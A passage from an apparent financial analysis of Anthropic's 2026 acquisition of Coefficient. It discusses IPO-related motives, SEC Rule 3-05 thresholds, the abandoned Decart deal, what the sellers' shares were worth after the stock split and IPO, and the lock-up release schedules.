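The reports of 26 March probably came too late to affect the terms, because even a small acquisition usually takes weeks to negotiate, but Anthropic could have told the sellers about its plans privately. The best place to look for evidence is Dimension's letter to its investors, which Newcomer posted for subscribers. A fund that had just accepted Anthropic shares for a start-up would want to explain how it expected to turn them into cash. If the letter discusses a listing, that would help explain why a seller accepted shares, but not why Anthropic wanted Coefficient.

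The other possible motive was to appeal to investors in the IPO. The Next Web observed that Anthropic's growth was overwhelmingly concentrated in coding, enterprise search and general productivity, and described healthcare and life sciences as a vast neighbouring market. Shares in a company are easier to sell if it has a second large market. Anthropic mentioned the Coefficient purchase in its prospectus, but it would probably have done so whatever its motive, so the mention hardly helps to identify that motive.

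Anthropic's behaviour in April suggests that it didn't buy Coefficient to impress investors. A company with that aim would normally announce the purchase, but Anthropic declined to comment, although it had announced its purchases of Bun and Vercept. Securities law restricts publicity before an offering, which might explain the silence, but it exempts announcements that a company makes more than 30 days before filing and that don't mention the offering. Anthropic submitted its draft about 60 days after the Coefficient story broke.

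In October, by contrast, Anthropic announced the Mithril purchase, made three months earlier, and a set of results from drug-development partners at about the time it published its S-1. It may well have been using its biology work to attract investors by then, but this is poor evidence of what it intended in the spring.

The Next Web's commercial explanation would hold even without an IPO. The IPO could still have been a motive, because a purchase that might bring in a new kind of customer also improves the prospectus. Separating the two motives would require evidence from inside Anthropic, such as a board paper or an account of when the talks with Coefficient began. The public evidence suggests that a likely listing made the shares easier for the sellers to accept, and that Anthropic would probably have wanted the team without one.

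### Coefficient, Decart and the rules on separate accounts

A company that is about to list sometimes has to publish the accounts of a business it has recently bought. Investors need them if the purchase is large enough to make the buyer's own past results a poor guide to its future. The SEC's Rule 3-05 sets the threshold at 20% and applies three tests:

- The price, compared with the buyer's market value, or with its total assets if its shares don't trade yet.
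- The target's assets, compared with the buyer's.
- The target's profit or loss, compared with the buyer's.

Coefficient was far too small to meet any of these tests. The $400 million price would reach 20% only if Anthropic's total assets at the end of 2025 were $2 billion or less, and Forge's *Anthropic stock* lists a $13 billion funding round that September. Coefficient's assets were probably a few million dollars. If it had lost $10 million since its founding, it would meet the third test only if Anthropic's profit or loss was $50 million or less. Small purchases also count together, but only if their combined size exceeds 50%.

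The lack of separate accounts for Coefficient would therefore not be a sign that Anthropic was hiding anything, but it means investors in the IPO had little chance of learning what Coefficient had spent or built.

Anthropic also considered buying Decart, which develops AI models that generate video in real time, for a reported $6 billion, 15 times the price of Coefficient. It dropped the plan in September 2026 after due diligence, the buyer's inspection of a target's finances, contracts and technology. A $6 billion purchase would reach the 20% threshold if Anthropic's assets at the end of 2025 were below $30 billion, which is quite possible because the cash from the February round came later. The rule gives buyers extra time for purchases below 50% that close shortly before an offering, so Decart's accounts might not have delayed the listing. Anthropic would still have had to explain a multibillion-dollar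 deal to investors within weeks of making it.

The abandoned Decart deal is some evidence against the idea that Anthropic was buying companies to make its IPO more attractive. Investors would have noticed a purchase of Decart far more than that of Coefficient, and Anthropic dropped the deal about a month before publishing its prospectus. But the approaching IPO could also have made Anthropic more cautious about a large purchase, or the inspection could have revealed a problem that would have ended the deal regardless of the IPO.

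### What the shares were worth later

The most direct way to value the sellers' shares is to estimate how many they received. Forge gives $259.14 as the price most investors paid in the February round. Anthropic then split its shares ten for one on 17 September, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic：于9月17日对授权、发行及流通的A类股票和N类股票实施了10比1的股票拆分* (2026). Each old share became ten new ones, so the February price is equivalent to $25.91 today:

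$400 million ÷ $25.914 = about 15.4 million shares

This assumes that the two sides used February's price, that the whole $400 million was in shares, and that the sellers still have all of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Price per share, adjusted for the split | Value of 15.4 million shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | Series G funding round | $25.91 | $400 million |
| 28 May | Series H funding round | $58.90 | $909 million |
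| 18 November | IPO offer price | $83.00 | $1.28 billion |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 | $1.72 billion |
| 19 November | First-day close | $97.17 | $1.50 billion |
| 20 November | Second-day close | $88.30 | $1.36 billion |
| 4 December | About 45% above the offer price | About $120 | $1.86 billion |

Cameron's *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) gives the first-day prices. The close that day was 17% above the offer price. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) gives the second-day close, and the December figure is from Fortune. The shares fell below $83 within a week of listing, so the total was briefly under $1.28 billion. Terrats argued in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that two such volatile weeks are the wrong way to judge the offering.

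If Dimension received half the shares and kept them, its stake was worth about $640 million at the offer price and $930 million in early December, which is more than the $800 million fund it closed in July. The hypothetical founder who received $45 million in shares would have had about $209 million in December.

The staff's gain is less unusual by Anthropic's own standards. If nine people had split the staff's shares equally, each portion would have been worth at most $22.2 million in April and $71 million at the offer price. Cameron values the options and other share awards held by Anthropic's employees at close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at that price, an average of up to $47 million for each of about 5,300 employees. Early employees raise that average a great deal, and Cameron quotes an outside estimate that at most 2,800 people have more than $10 million.

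#### Checking the estimate against valuations

Using Anthropic's valuation instead of its share price gives a slightly higher figure. Investors in the May round valued the company at $900 billion before their own investment, 2.37 times its February valuation. At that ratio, the sellers' $400 million in shares would be worth $947 million instead of $909 million. The figure is higher because Anthropic issued other shares between the two rounds, for example to staff, so the value of the whole company rose faster than the value of each share.

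The same method also gives a value for the sellers' shares at the IPO. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported that the offer price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Subtracting the roughly $118 billion of new money leaves about $1.38 trillion, which is 1.43 times the May valuation and would make the sellers' shares worth $1.36 billion. The $1.28 billion estimate from the share price is better because it doesn't count shares issued to other people as a gain for the sellers.

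The valuation also has to count the right shares. The $1.5 trillion figure is fully diluted, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), so it includes shares that people could still obtain through options and similar rights. Multiplying the offer price by the 13.4 billion shares that already existed gives only $1.1 trillion. Cameron seems to mix the two kinds of valuation. He writes that Anthropic's valuation fell from over $2 trillion to $1.27 trillion on the first day, a drop of more than a third, but the closing price was only 13% below the first trade. Probably only the higher valuation includes options.

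On a fully diluted basis, the sellers' share of Anthropic fell from 0.105% in February to about 0.085% at the IPO, but the company was worth much more by then.

#### How much depends on the April share price

The agreed share price is the weakest part of the estimate. If the sellers received common shares valued at 20% less than February's price, they got 19.3 million shares, worth $1.60 billion at the offer price. If the agreed price was twice February's, they got 7.7 million shares, worth $640 million.

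The closing date matters for the same reason. TechCrunch's sources said the deal had closed by early April, which suggests the shares were valued at the February price, but BioSpace found the date unclear. If the deal had closed after the May round at the new price, $400 million would have bought 6.8 million shares, worth $560 million at the offer price and about $820 million in early December. The sellers gained under all of these assumptions, but their gain at the offer price ranges from about $160 million to $1.2 billion.

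### When can the sellers turn the shares into cash?

Companies and their banks usually make existing shareholders sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell their shares for typically 180 days after a listing. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering a longer lock-up and letting some shareholders sell in the offering itself.

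It did both, to a degree. Existing shareholders sold 23.6 million shares in the IPO, only 2% of the total, and nothing in the coverage suggests that Coefficient's owners were among them. The lock-up covers about 15.5 billion shares, including those people could obtain through options and other rights, and releases them in stages over roughly a year. MarketWatch took these dates and maximum amounts from the final prospectus:

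| Release date | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|
| First trading day, 19 November 2026 | 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

Further releases follow later earnings reports. The first-day release covered current and former employees and consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. EconoTimes reported that it was capped at 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. Former Coefficient staff who now work at Anthropic belong to this group, but Dimension, an investor, doesn't.

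The early releases are of little use to the sellers, because the federal resale rules for unregistered shares normally prevent them from selling on the market before about 16 February 2027, after the first five dates in the table. Shares that Anthropic granted to the staff as pay may be an exception, because companies usually register those when they list.

By mid-February the lock-up will have released at most 1.6 billion shares, about a tenth of those it covers. If the releases applied equally to everyone, Coefficient's former owners could then sell about 1.6 million of their 15.4 million shares. The release after the annual results would roughly double the number they could sell. Their terms may differ, because sellers who accept a private company's shares sometimes negotiate their own.

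The $1.86 billion in the table is therefore what the shares would have sold for if the owners had been free to sell them in early December. Kramer, the investor who wrote the MarketWatch article, warned that the releases could push the price down over the following year by more than doubling the number of shares available to trade. That could happen, but the release dates are public, so buyers have presumably allowed for some of the selling already. The price would have to fall to $25.91, 69% below the offer price, for the sellers' shares to be worth $400 million again.

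In April, the sellers could only guess when they would be able to sell their shares. A listing in October followed by a standard lock-up would have let them sell from about April 2027. The actual arrangement should let them sell some shares a little sooner, but they will have to wait longer to sell all of them.

### Does the later rise justify the April price?

Anthropic's shares rose 3.2-fold between February and the IPO, but that shows very little about whether Coefficient was worth $400 million, because the shares would have risen just as much if Anthropic had used them to buy an unrelated business.

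Growth in Anthropic's main business is enough to explain the rise in its share price. Its run-rate revenue was $14 billion in February, and its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion is equivalent to $67 billion a year, 4.8 times as much. Coefficient's team may have contributed something investors valued, but the effect on the price would be too small to see.

The rise in Anthropic's share price made the purchase more expensive for its other shareholders. The shares it paid were worth $1.28 billion at the offer price, $880 million more than a $400 million cash payment. Coefficient must now have added about $1.28 billion to Anthropic's value for those shareholders to be as well off as they would have been without the purchase.

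A fair test of the April price would use what the two sides could have known at the time about the team, the alternatives and the likely value of Anthropic's shares. Neither side knew that Anthropic's value would more than double by late May, so the increase doesn't prove that the price was too high. If the shares had halved instead, the purchase would have cost Anthropic's shareholders $200 million, but that wouldn't have shown that Coefficient was a bargain.

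The May round raises a doubt about the last of these. Investors paid 2.27 times February's share price eight weeks after the Coefficient story broke, and part of that rise had probably happened before the deal. If the value of Anthropic's shares grew at a steady rate between the two rounds, it was about 47% higher on 2 April than in February. Shares worth $400 million at the February price would then have been worth about $590 million on the day the deal became public. The growth may have been much less steady, since Anthropic's revenue and investors' enthusiasm could have jumped in April or May. But if the two sides did use the February price, Anthropic probably paid more than the headline figure.
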